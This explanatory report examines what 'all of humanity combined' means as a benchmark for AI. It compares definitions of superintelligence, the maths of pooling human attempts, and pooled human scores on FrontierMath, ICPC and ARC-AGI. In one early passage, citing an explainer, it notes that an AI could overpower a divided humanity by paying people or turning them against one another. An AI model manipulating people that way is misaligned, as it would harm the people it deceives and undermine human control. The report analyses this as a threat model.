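# What "all of humanity combined" should assume about coordination when used as a benchmark for AI

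## What does "smarter than all of humanity combined" leave unsaid?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that does intellectual work far better than people do. The British statistician I. J. Good called such a machine "ultraintelligent" in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about it as "superintelligence" since the late 1990s. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means a system that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people do. Anyone who uses either term needs some level of human performance to compare the machine with. Writers have chosen the ordinary adult, the trained professional, the best living specialist and, most ambitiously, all of humanity combined.

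Comparisons between AI and everybody at once tend to use phrases like "smarter than all of humanity combined". According to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026), Musk expects AI to be smarter than any human by 2027 at the latest, and smarter than humanity collectively in about five years. *How can an AGI be smarter than all of humanity?*, an explainer on AI safety, lists several ways a machine might get there: thinking faster, running at a larger scale, using better algorithms, or making copies of itself that coordinate.

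People who use the phrase seldom say how the humans are supposed to be working together. The explainer, for example, treats humanity in two different ways. Most of it describes humanity as a single competitor whose joint efforts an AI might or might not exceed. It ends by warning that an AI could overpower humanity without being smarter than all of it combined, since "humanity is not unified" and the AI could pay people or turn them against each other. An AI could outdo a divided humanity long before it outdid a united one.

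The word "all" is also ambiguous. If a bear weighs more than all the people in a lift, it may weigh more than the heaviest of them, say 110 kilos, or more than all ten together, say 750. But if the bear is taller than all the people in the lift, that can only mean it is taller than the tallest, because nobody adds up heights. "Better than all humans" can likewise mean better than each person or better than everyone together. On some tasks people's abilities can be added together, as weights can, while on others the only meaningful comparison is with the best person, as it is with height.

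### Definitions that count people one at a time

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined the ultraintelligent machine as one that is far better than "any man however clever" at every kind of intellectual work. "Any man" is singular, and "however clever" extends the comparison to the most capable people, so Good's standard is the best expert, meaning the single living person who does best on the task in question. This is still a demanding standard because the best chess player is not the best chemist, and the machine has to beat a different person at each activity.

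Good used the definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which it surpasses any human. This step is less secure when machines are designed by teams. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) put the number of engineers behind a new computer chip at about 400. A machine that outdoes each of those engineers may still fall short of all 400 working together, in which case it cannot yet improve on their work by itself. Perhaps Good meant the word "far" to cover this, since a big enough lead over every engineer would presumably carry the machine past the whole team. But the size of the lead needed depends on how the engineers' work combines, which the definition doesn't address.

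In 1998, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, he wrote, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. That is a fair reason not to call a company a superintelligence, but it means that the 1998 comparison omits the best human performance on tasks that need a company. A machine could meet Bostrom's definition and still be worse than an aircraft manufacturer at designing an airliner.

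In his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described superintelligence in two ways. The looser description is of an intellect that greatly exceeds "the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest, which could mean humans individually or collectively. The other, which Wilks (2019) quoted in a Gresham College lecture, is of intellects that greatly outperform "the best current human minds" across many very general domains. This surely refers to individual minds, since singling out the best ones would be odd if the comparison were with everybody's joint work. Bostrom discusses groups under a separate heading, collective superintelligence.

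Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, a reference entry last updated in 2016, graded machine performance in a domain on a scale that includes "strongly superhuman", meaning better than all humans by a significant margin. This again leaves open whether the machine must beat each person individually or everyone working together. The grade below it, "weakly superhuman", describes a machine that beats everyone most of the time and most people every time. That grade compares the machine with individuals, so the higher one probably does too. Yudkowsky put "optimal" above both grades, for tasks on which nothing can do better. His example is tic-tac-toe, where a machine that plays perfectly still cannot win against a careful human. One child who knows the game plays it as well as eight billion people could, so no AI could meet a benchmark that required it to beat humanity at literally everything.

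### A definition with the word "combined" in it

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) explicitly compares AI with groups. He writes that superintelligent systems could supplant companies, nations or a whole civilisation, whereas a lesser system would supplant individuals. He defines the terms in the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, which begins with the problem with "human-level" AI. People differ enormously in what they can do, and ability has many dimensions, so there is no one human level for a machine to reach.

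Aguirre therefore sets a high bar for "full" AGI. It must do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and be able to learn new skills and apply them in new domains. He writes that no individual human has that kind of intelligence, but that large collections of top experts would "if combined". Superintelligence goes further and outperforms "collective human expertise" in generality, quality, speed or some other measure.

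It is easy to read too much into "combined" in the AGI definition. A machine at top-expert level on every task is as good as the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law. Humanity could match it by sending the right person to each task, without the experts ever meeting. This is Good's standard again, a comparison with the best individual at each task. An AI could reach it while remaining well behind what the chemist and the lawyer achieve when they work on a patent together.

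But Aguirre also offers a picture that is more generous to the humans, asking the reader to imagine the ten most capable people they know of combined into one person who is tireless, quick and always motivated. That person would have an advantage over ten people working together, because they would need no meetings, would have no colleagues to misunderstand, and would know everything that both the engineer and the psychologist among the ten knew. This is close to perfect coordination, or beyond it, since ten separate people could not share a memory however they were organized.

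"Collective human expertise" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean everything experts know between them, or what they can get done together, under either today's institutions or better ones. Aguirre's baseline for superintelligence is a large number of AGIs running at 100 times human speed with "terrific coordination capacity". He therefore specifies good coordination among the machines but doesn't specify how well the humans coordinate.

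### Three readings and a lost ring

In this report, "the bar" means the performance an AI must exceed on a given task to count as beating humanity combined. There are three natural ways to set it, and a small invented case shows that they can give very different bars.

Suppose a woman has lost a ring in a field next to a village of 100 people, and it will be dark in an hour. The field is divided into 100 plots. Searching a plot takes one person the whole hour, and whoever searches the right plot finds the ring. The score is the chance of finding the ring before dark. Everyone searches equally well, so the best expert, searching alone, has the same 1% chance as anyone else.

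One reading is pooled separate efforts, where people work without contact and someone later adds up their results or keeps the best one. In this case, each of the 100 villagers searches a plot picked at random, without telling the others. Some plots get three searchers and many get none. The chance that all 100 people miss the right plot is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance that someone finds the ring is about 63%.

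Another is humanity as organised, which performs as well as its present institutions, incentives and communication allow. This figure has to be found by observation, because no formula gives it. Suppose only half the village turns out, because the rest are busy or not very interested in finding a neighbour's ring. A warden using a bad map assigns two people to the same plot in five cases. The 50 searchers then cover 45 different plots, so the chance of finding the ring is 45%.

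The remaining reading is ideally coordinated humanity, in which the same people, with the same time and tools, organise themselves as well as possible for the task. If each villager searches a different plot, the chance of finding the ring is 100%. Free telephone calls alone would not be enough to achieve this, because someone has to propose the division, and the other 99 have to accept it and care enough about the ring to come.

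Suppose a machine can search 50 plots in the hour, which gives it a 50% chance of success. It is fifty times better than any one villager and narrowly beats the village as organised. But it loses to 100 people who search without talking to each other, and loses badly to the same people with a plan. Whether it is "better than the whole village combined" depends on which version of the village the phrase refers to.

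The order of the bars in the example depends partly on the numbers chosen. Pooled separate efforts came out above the village as organised because pooling assumed that all 100 people search, while only half of the real village did. With 80 volunteers and a decent map, the order would reverse. In general, ideal coordination never sets the lowest bar, since an ideal organiser could always copy the present arrangement, send everyone off alone, or hand the job to the best expert. Humanity as organised can set the lowest bar, because a real group can do worse than its own best member, for instance by not listening to her. "Better than everyone together" is therefore sometimes an easier test to pass than "better than each".

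### How efforts combine depends on the task

The ring hunt is one kind of task, and other kinds would have given different gaps. Three friends with individual scores of 10, 6 and 2 could have very different combined scores. If they are shelling peas and the scores are kilos per hour, their combined score is the sum, 18. If they are answering a quiz question and the scores are the hardest level each can manage, it is the maximum, 10, because the other two add nothing. If they are roped together on a mountain and the scores are their climbing speeds, it is the minimum, 2. An AI that scores 12 beats them at the quiz and on the mountain but loses at the peas. "Combined" therefore has no meaning until we know the type of task, because the task determines the rule for turning many performances into one.

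Psychologists who study groups have sorted tasks along these lines for decades, and Ivan Steiner's scheme of 1972 is among the better-known ones. Five types matter for comparing AI with humanity:

- One correct answer suffices: somebody at the table remembers the actor's name, and then the whole table has it.
- Output adds up: more people picking apples means more apples.
- Every part must work: a car needs its engine, its brakes and its steering, and two out of three will not do.
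- Steps must follow in order: dough has to rise before it goes into the oven.
- The task is a contest against opponents: a chess team does well or badly only relative to whoever sits across the board.

The University of Oregon's *Task performance*, a set of teaching notes, gives the expected result for several of these. When members' outputs are added together, the group exceeds its best member. When one correct answer is enough, the group should match its best member if it recognises who that is. When every part must work, the worst member sets the level, though matching people to parts can help if the task can be divided. This matters a lot for humanity, which can keep people away from critical work they do badly. The notes add that groups often fall short of their potential, which psychologists call process loss.

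Adding people also speeds up some tasks only slightly. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster. Ten ordinary people searching in parallel would probably find it only a bit faster than one of them, depending on how much they differ and whether they complement each other. The notes also give the example of a baker, who can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Where steps must follow in order, a hundred bakers can make a hundred cakes in the time one baker takes to make one, but they can't have the first cake ready much sooner.

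The number of people on a side can matter surprisingly little in a contest. *How can an AGI be smarter than all of humanity?* cites "Kasparov versus the World", a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands that included other grandmasters. The explainer takes the game as a sign that an AI well above any individual could also be above humanity's joint efforts. This is plausible for chess, since a team plays one move at a time and a thousand good suggestions help only as much as the one it picks. The game is weak evidence about tasks such as picking apples, where each person's work adds to the total. The team was also organised in one particular way, so the result does not show how the same players would have done with better organisation.

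Real tasks do not always fit one category. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the tug of war as its example of a task where efforts add up, but a tug of war is also a contest. *The Task Space*, an article on research into teams, argues more generally that the usual categories are too broad and that researchers do not agree on which features of a task matter most. It notes that solving an equation and filling in a crossword both count as tasks with a correct answer, yet they differ in how much they gain from vocabulary, mathematical reasoning or working together. This difference matters for the benchmark because a group is probably no better at solving the equation than its best mathematician, but it can finish a crossword that none of its members could finish alone. One person knows the river in Siberia, another knows the opera, and each word they fill in gives the other some letters.

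## How high is the bar if people work separately and their results are pooled?

Pooled separate efforts is the easiest of the three readings to calculate. People who never meet can't help or hinder one another, so we can calculate the combined result from how well each person does alone. The calculation is simplest for a checkable task, meaning one where a correct answer is easy to recognise once somebody has produced it. For example, opening a combination lock may take hours of trying, but everyone can see when it is open.

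### The chance that at least one person succeeds

Suppose each of N people has a chance p of solving a problem, and one person's success tells us nothing about another's. Each person fails with chance 1 − p, so, as with the villagers searching random plots for the ring, all of them fail with chance (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one person succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p, the chance that one person solves a problem, is one in a thousand, a pool of 1,000 people has about a 63% chance of containing a solver, and a pool of 10,000 has a chance of over 99.9%. An AI that solved half of such problems would be 500 times as likely as a typical person to solve one, but would still do worse than the pool of 1,000. A pool's chance of success depends on the expected number of solvers, which is N (the number of people) times p. The pool succeeds about 63% of the time when that number is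 one, 95% when it is three, and almost always when it is ten.

*Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) used this formula to reinterpret a 1932 experiment by the psychologist M. E. Shaw. Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. In one puzzle, three jealous husbands and their wives had to cross a river in a boat that holds three. It was solved by 14% of the individuals and 60% of the groups, and Shaw credited the discussion within the groups. Lorge and Solomon pointed out that if four people working separately each have a 14% chance of solving the puzzle, there is a 46% chance that at least one of them will. With only five groups, 60% is not clearly different from 46%. The formula also did well on a puzzle about moving stacked discs, predicting that 33% of the groups would solve it, when 40% did.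 It failed on the third puzzle, about missionaries and cannibals. No individual solved that one, so the formula predicted that no group would, but three of the five did.

Psychologists have since used the formula as a baseline for groups whose members talk to each other. Hoppe tested it in a thesis, *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, and noted that a group may beat an individual simply because it contains more people.

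Lorge and Solomon also tried a model in which a puzzle has two stages. Suppose 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second, and the rest neither. Four people picked at random then have a 48% chance of including someone who can do the whole puzzle. If they can hand each other half-finished solutions, the group's chance of solving it rises to 61%. Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to match Shaw's result, so the match is not evidence for the model. But the model does show that pooling separate efforts leaves out the gain from passing on unfinished work, which is 13 percentage points here.

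### Problems that nobody can solve

So far every problem has been equally hard. Now suppose that half of all problems are out of reach for everyone alive, perhaps because they need an idea that nobody has had, and that each person has a 0.002 chance on each of the others. Individuals still solve one problem in a thousand on average, exactly as before. The pool does much worse:

| People in the pool | All problems equally hard | Half of them out of reach |
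| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | just under 50% |
| 8 billion | practically 100% | 50% |

An AI that solved 55% of the problems would do worse than a thousand people according to the middle column, but better than all of humanity according to the right-hand column.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves the general version of this. The paper studies a language model that attempts the same problem many times, but the same mathematics applies to many people attempting it once each. The pool's success rate can never exceed the share of problems that an attempt has some chance of solving. Putting the average success rate into the simple formula also gives too high an answer whenever some problems are harder than others, because many of the extra attempts are wasted on easy problems that somebody has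 already solved or on problems that no number of attempts will solve.

The error can be large in practice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, on 128 competition mathematics problems. On average, the model solved a problem on 27% of its attempts. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. The figure calculated from the measured rate for each problem was only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. Switching to a different model helped less than one might hope, since the two tended to fail on the same problems (their success rates had a correlation of 0.80). People presumably differ from each other more than two language models do, but they also learn from the same textbooks and live at the same point in the history of science, so their failures surely overlap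 too.

It is hard to tell an impossible problem from a very difficult one. Iyengar's data came from the project behind *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which collected a very large number of attempts per problem. With enough attempts, the model got at least one right answer on 98% of the problems, so most of the problems it "almost never" solved were possible.

This uncertainty is much worse for humanity because there are eight billion people. Suppose 1,000 people try a problem and all fail. Perhaps nobody alive could solve it. But if each person had a one in 10,000 chance, all 1,000 would still fail about 90% of the time, even though about 800,000 people in the world would succeed if they tried. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that with a fixed number of attempts at each problem, even testing an unlimited number of problems can't determine how the success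 rate would grow with many more attempts. Calculating humanity's bar from an experiment with a few hundred people therefore requires an assumption about the hardest problems.

### When the pool is no better than the best expert

In the simple formula, everyone has the same chance and luck decides who succeeds. At the other extreme, skill is completely stable and luck plays no part. If a thousand people read an eye chart, the best result is the smallest line that the sharpest-eyed person can read, and the other 999 people don't improve it. On a task like this, the bar for pooled separate efforts is exactly the best expert's performance.

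Pooled results can beat the best expert's when people are good at different things. If Ana can answer questions 1 to 6 of a ten-question quiz and Ben can answer 1 to 4, together they score 6, the same as Ana alone. If Ben can answer 5 to 9 instead, they score 9 together, though neither scores more than 6 alone. This gap depends on treating the quiz as one task. If each question is a separate task, their pooled answer to each one is no better than the best expert's on that question.

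Luck can produce a gap between the pool and its best member even on a single task. Suppose the best expert has a 20% chance of solving a problem and each of 1,000 amateurs has a 0.2% chance. The chance that at least one of them solves it is 89%, more than four times the expert's chance alone. But nine extra attempts by the expert would raise the chance by as much as adding the 1,000 amateurs does, provided each attempt was independent of the others.

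Many tasks are scored rather than marked pass or fail. Suppose each person's score is a random draw from a bell curve and we keep the best one. The expected best score is about 2.5 standard deviations above average for 100 people, 3.9 for 10,000, 4.9 for a million and 6.4 for eight billion. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 10,000 people would score about 158, which is 58 points above average. Adding everyone else in the world would raise the best score by less than 40 points, to about 196. Beyond 10,000 people, each tenfold increase adds roughly half a standard deviation, and the gain keeps shrinking.

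These figures don't measure how far the pool is ahead of the best expert, since the person at 6.4 may be the best expert. To find the gap, we have to separate skill from luck. Suppose skill varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1, and luck varies from attempt to attempt with a standard deviation of 0.5. Results then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. The most skilled of eight billion people will average about 6.4, while the best single result will be about 6.4 × 1.12, or 7.2. An AI would have to score about 7.2 instead of 6.4 to beat the pool, a fairly modest increase. If luck were only a tenth as variable as skill, the two bars would be almost identical.

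Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and if extreme results are more common than a bell curve implies, adding people helps more. But eight billion draws is a generous count, because most people have never studied organic chemistry, for example, and won't find a new synthesis by luck.

People may also try less hard when there are many of them. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examined 9,661 programming contests on the platform TopCoder, where groups of different sizes had worked on the same problems. Scores generally fell as the number of competitors rose, which the paper attributes to weaker incentives, since each person had less chance of winning. The best score fell less than the others, and it rose on problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, where it was unclear which approach would work. On more routine problems,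 the loss of effort outweighed the benefit of extra attempts. The pooled reading leaves out this loss when it treats p as fixed while N grows. That is reasonable for a hypothetical benchmark, but it makes the pool stronger than a real crowd would be.

### Somebody has to recognise the right answer

All of this assumes that someone can effortlessly pick out a correct answer from thousands of wrong ones. Test-makers can because they have an answer key, but people working on an unsolved problem don't have one. The research group Epoch AI relied on a key when it pooled the results of human teams on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

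Iyengar worked out what happens when the checking is imperfect. Let s be the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, right or wrong, and let a be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted. If we pick at random among the accepted answers, our chance of ending up with a right one is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which stays the same however many people join. As the pool grows, the second factor, the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, approaches 1.

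In the earlier case, p is one in a thousand, so 100,000 attempts will produce 100 right answers and 99,900 wrong ones. If the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones, it will accept 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers will be right. The pool can therefore never do better than about 9%, whether it has a thousand members or eight billion. With perfect checking, a thousand people reached 63%. When right answers are rare, the checker has to accept wrong ones at an even lower rate, or the bar for humanity falls to a level that a fairly mediocre AI could beat.

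Adding more checkers may not solve this, because they can make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight AI judges. People can test computer programs by running them, but even that is only a partial check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) used ordinary test suites to select programs and stricter ones to grade them, and found failures that the ordinary tests had missed.

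If there is no way to check the answers and we pick one at random, the pool of 10,000 does exactly as well as one average member. If we take a vote instead, more attempts make the result settle on the most common answer, whether or not it is right, as Bay and Yearick showed for language models. Suppose we ask 10,000 people for the capital of Australia. Thousands may write Canberra, but if slightly more write Sydney, the vote returns Sydney. Asking a million people would only make that outcome more certain. On the mathematics problems described above, voting levelled off near 43%, although the attempts included a correct answer 98% of the time.

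People have trouble choosing among their own ideas too. *Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) compared people who brainstormed together with people who worked apart and pooled their ideas. Those who worked apart produced more ideas, and their ideas were more original but less feasible. However, the ideas they selected as best were no better than those selected by the groups that had talked, and neither kind of group chose significantly better than chance.

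The pooled bar could be far below the best expert's level when answers are hard to check, as with a military strategy or an economic policy. The expert's answer could be chosen because of her reputation, but then the rest of the pool would add nothing. The very high bars that the simple formula gives are justified only for tasks whose results can be checked, such as finding a proof that software can verify.

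### Adding up capacity instead of results

When people's output adds up, as it does in apple picking, checking matters less because nobody has to find the best apple. Each extra person raises the bar by the same amount, so an AI has to produce a lot to clear it.

Some writers apply this kind of sum to thinking, comparing the total capacity of machines with that of all human brains. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil put one brain at 10^16 calculations per second. He rounded the human population to ten billion, which gives a total of 10^26 calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2049. Since society spends far more than $1,000 on computers, the world would get there sooner. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' summary of the book's argument,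 new machines in the early 2030s would add about as much capacity each year as all living people have, and by the mid-2040s the yearly addition would be a billion times human capacity.

The total depends heavily on what one counts. Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 is for reproducing what the brain's regions do. He estimated about 10^19 for simulating individual neurons and their connections in detail, which would make humanity's total a thousand times larger.

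Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar comparison at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. He said that data centres could hold "more of the world's intellectual capacity" than everything outside them by the end of 2028, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported the same wording. He called the statement extraordinary and added that "of course we could be wrong". He repeated the prediction at a BlackRock event the following month, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, paraphrased it as data centres overtaking "human capacity". In February, Altman didn't specify human capacity or give a unit for measuring intellectual capacity. He was describing the larger share of a total, which is different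 from doing better than everybody at some task. He made a separate claim about performance in the February speech, that a superintelligence would at some point do better research than the best scientists, but this compares it with individuals.

Equal capacity would not mean equal performance. Kurzweil himself wrote that computing power is "necessary but not sufficient", since a machine also needs the right software. He argued that machines would be better than brains, partly because they are accurate and can run constantly at full power. AI Impacts replied that some advantages don't make a machine better overall.

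Adding workers also increases total capacity on tasks where it doesn't improve the pooled results. A thousand ten-year-olds have far more brainpower between them than one mathematician, and can do far more long division in an afternoon, but none of them will prove a new theorem in number theory. Similarly, a data centre running a million copies of a model has a million times the capacity of a single copy, but if one copy has no chance of solving a problem, neither do the million.

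An AI also doesn't always need to match humanity's computing capacity to win. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat every living player with far less computing power than Kurzweil attributed to a single brain. Most of humanity's 10^26 calculations per second go to seeing, walking, talking and everything else brains do, and very few to chess.

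## What happens when AI benchmarks pool human scores?

Some AI benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, report what a group of people achieved between them as well as what a typical person achieved. The clearest case is a mathematics competition that Epoch AI held at MIT in 2025 to get a human score for FrontierMath, a set of about 300 problems. The problems range from late-undergraduate level to ones that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

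### Eight teams against one model

About forty people took part. Some were undergraduates with strong competition records and others had graduate training in a relevant field. Epoch split them into eight teams of four or five and gave each team 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. Seven problems were "general" ones that a good undergraduate could attempt. The other 16 were research-level and covered topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch gave extra points for hard problems and for getting answers in several fields, and paid prizes to the top three teams.

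The teams generally solved three to six of the 23 problems, or 13% to 26%, and averaged 19%. The AI, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini-medium, solved five, or 22%. The pooled score, which counts every problem that at least one team solved, was eight, or about 35%.

The model solved five problems, more than the average team but one fewer than the best team. Together, the teams solved those five and three others. These differences are small, and Epoch described the model and the average team as roughly on par. Still, someone could say that AI had caught up with "human performance" if that meant the average team, but not if it meant all the teams combined.

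Epoch thought that 35% was too generous to the humans, because pooling gave them up to eight attempts at each problem against the model's one. It also thought that 19% was too harsh, because none of the eight teams had specialists in all four advanced fields. Its own estimate for the competition was around 20% to 30%.

The objection's strength depends on why pooling helped. Pooling can fill a gap in knowledge, as when one team solves a topology problem that another team had no topologist to attempt, or it can just add attempts, as when eight equally qualified teams try a problem and one gets lucky. Extra attempts distort a measure of how good a strong team is, which is what Epoch wanted to know, but not a measure of what humanity can do combined, since having a lot of people to try things is one of humanity's real advantages. AI models gain from extra attempts too, though. Epoch AI's *Less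 than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5's score rose from 29% with one try at each problem to 46% with 32.

The competition was also harder than the benchmark it was meant to represent. Research-level problems made up 70% of it but only 40% of the full FrontierMath set, so Epoch reweighted the results:

| | On the 23 problems | Adjusted to the full benchmark |
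| --- | --- | --- |
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% | about 37% |
| All eight teams pooled | 35% | 52% |

Epoch doubted this adjustment, with good reason. It had already run o4-mini-medium on the full benchmark, where the model scored 19%, about half of what the adjustment implies. Perhaps the competition's easier problems were unusually easy for their level, in which case the adjusted human figures are too high as well. Whether the model beats the average team, whose adjusted score is 30%, also depends on which of the model's scores we use. Its adjusted score of 37% is higher than the team's, but its actual score of 19% on the full benchmark is lower.

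### Why the pool solved so few problems

Under the simple formula for pooling separate efforts, eight independent teams with a 19% chance of solving each of 23 equally hard problems would together solve about 81% of them, or nearly 19 problems, but the real teams together solved eight.

The eight teams mostly solved the same problems. They averaged 19% on 23 problems, which makes about 35 correct answers in all. Those answers covered only eight problems, so on average more than four teams solved each of the eight, and no team solved any of the other 15.

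Differences in specialist knowledge don't explain all of this. Epoch looked separately at the eight problems that needed no more than an undergraduate background. The teams averaged around 50% on these, so the formula predicts a pooled score above 99%. Together, they actually solved six of the eight, or 75%. The forty mathematically gifted participants solved only two of the other 15 problems between them.

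The teams' failure to solve 15 of the problems doesn't mean those problems are beyond humanity. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, and a team that worked through all 23 together would have had under 12 minutes for each. Eight failures also aren't enough to tell whether a problem is very hard or impossible. If every team had a 1% chance on each of the 15, 100 such teams would probably solve nine or ten of them, and the pooled score would rise to about 76%. If the chance was zero, the score would stay at 35% however many teams entered.

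Faulty problems could also have held the score down. In June 2026 Epoch released an update to FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If the competition's problems had errors at the same rate, nine or ten of the 23 were affected. A team or an AI that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong.

AI has since gone well past the teams. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, whose problems are harder than any in the competition. henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, added that the model had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. The 2025 competition stopped at Tier 3, so it offers no pooled human score to compare with the 98%. But a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems would surely score above 35%, or 52%,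 on easier ones.

### A contest where the best team matched the pool

The world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) give a larger pool and a cleaner comparison. In 2025, 139 teams of three students had five hours to write programs for 12 problems, and a judge checked each program as it came in.

The final scoreboard from ICPC (2025) lists every team's result on every problem, which is enough to calculate all the bars. The average team solved 6.4 problems, and the winner, St. Petersburg State University, solved 11. The other 138 teams solved no problem that the winner hadn't, so in this contest the bar for pooled separate efforts is the same as the bar for the best competitor.

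St. Petersburg, the best team, only just matched the pool's score of 11. Only two teams solved Problem G. St. Petersburg solved it on the third attempt, with two minutes left. The National University of Singapore, which finished 25th with eight problems overall, had solved it about half an hour earlier. If St. Petersburg had run out of time, its score would have dropped to 10, but the pool's would have stayed at 11. One advantage of pooling is that the score depends less on how any one team performs that day.

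No team solved Problem C, which asked for the fastest way to fill a set of reservoirs through a network of ducts, and only four teams submitted anything for it. The result doesn't prove much about humanity as a whole, since the contest is open only to students.

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the same five hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. It beat the average team by more than five problems, but beat the best team and the whole pool by only one. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the system used two models, and its first answer was right on 11 problems. The hardest problem took nine submissions. One of the two models, GPT-5, answered 11 correctly, which would have tied with the pool. Because the 2025 score was perfect, later models cannot improve on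 it.

Google's result is harder to classify because it depends on what counts as a task. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reported that a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, including Problem C, which took it less than half an hour. If the whole contest counts as one task, Gemini lost to the 139 teams combined, with 10 problems solved to their 11. If each problem counts as a task, it beat them on Problem C, lost on two others and tied on nine. The claim that AI has "done something all the humans combined couldn't" is therefore true of Problem C but not of the contest as a whole.

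### How selecting the tasks produces a score of 100%

Epoch and ICPC set their problems before people attempted them, and an unsolved problem counted against the humans. Other benchmarks use people to choose the problems, which changes what the pooled score means.

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests from the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to guess the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the first version's private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. Between them they solved every puzzle, so their pooled score was 100%, only two or three percentage points above what each scored alone.

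The human figure for the second version, ARC-AGI-2, is again 100%, but it has a different origin. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report testing candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public, who received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each puzzle they solved. A puzzle went forward only if at least two people solved it, or at least one part of it, within two attempts. On average, nine or ten people tried each puzzle. More than 300 candidates had fewer than two solvers, and people "solved 100%" of the evaluation sets because the designers kept such puzzles out of them.

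As an extreme example of this kind of selection, suppose a designer writes 1,000 puzzles, each of which one person in ten can solve, and shows each puzzle to ten people. By luck, about 264 puzzles will have two or more solvers. If the designer keeps only those, humans have solved 100% of the test. But a fresh panel of ten people would include a solver for only about 65% of the same puzzles, and a typical person would still solve 10%.

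Under the same rule, Epoch would have dropped every problem that no team solved in its competition, leaving eight. With the same answers, the human pool would have scored 100% instead of 35%, and o4-mini-medium would have scored 63% instead of 22%.

ARC-AGI-2's puzzles are much easier than those in the invented example, so selection distorts the pooled figure less. The semi-private set, which the foundation uses to score commercial models, has 120 puzzles. An average of about 4.8 people solved each one, so the average success rate was about 53% or lower. At that rate, a new panel of ten would almost always include a solver, except on the hardest puzzles. The 100% is therefore probably close to what such a panel would score. But it is far above what one person would score, and a reader who sees "humans: 100%" on a leaderboard will probably imagine one person.

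Nobody measured the best expert either. At the median pace of 2.3 minutes per grid, a person could finish about 40 grids in a 90-minute session, far too few to cover all 120 puzzles. Perhaps some people could solve every puzzle, but the testing wasn't designed to find them.

In May 2025, the best models scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, below all of these bars. By early 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Think had reached about 85%, well above the average person but still below the official human score of 100%, which even a perfect AI could only tie. The foundation suspects that the developers' training data included many similar puzzles, intentionally or not. In one test, a Gemini model used ARC's numbering of the colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

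Chollet and colleagues also pooled the scores of computer programs. In a 2020 contest on the first version of ARC, the best program solved 20% of the private puzzles, while 49% were solved by at least one program. They treated the 49% as a sign of a weakness in the test, not as AI's score, because the successful programs mostly worked by brute-force search. That may well be right, but they counted a pooled score as an achievement when it came from people.

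### From the second-best player to the median

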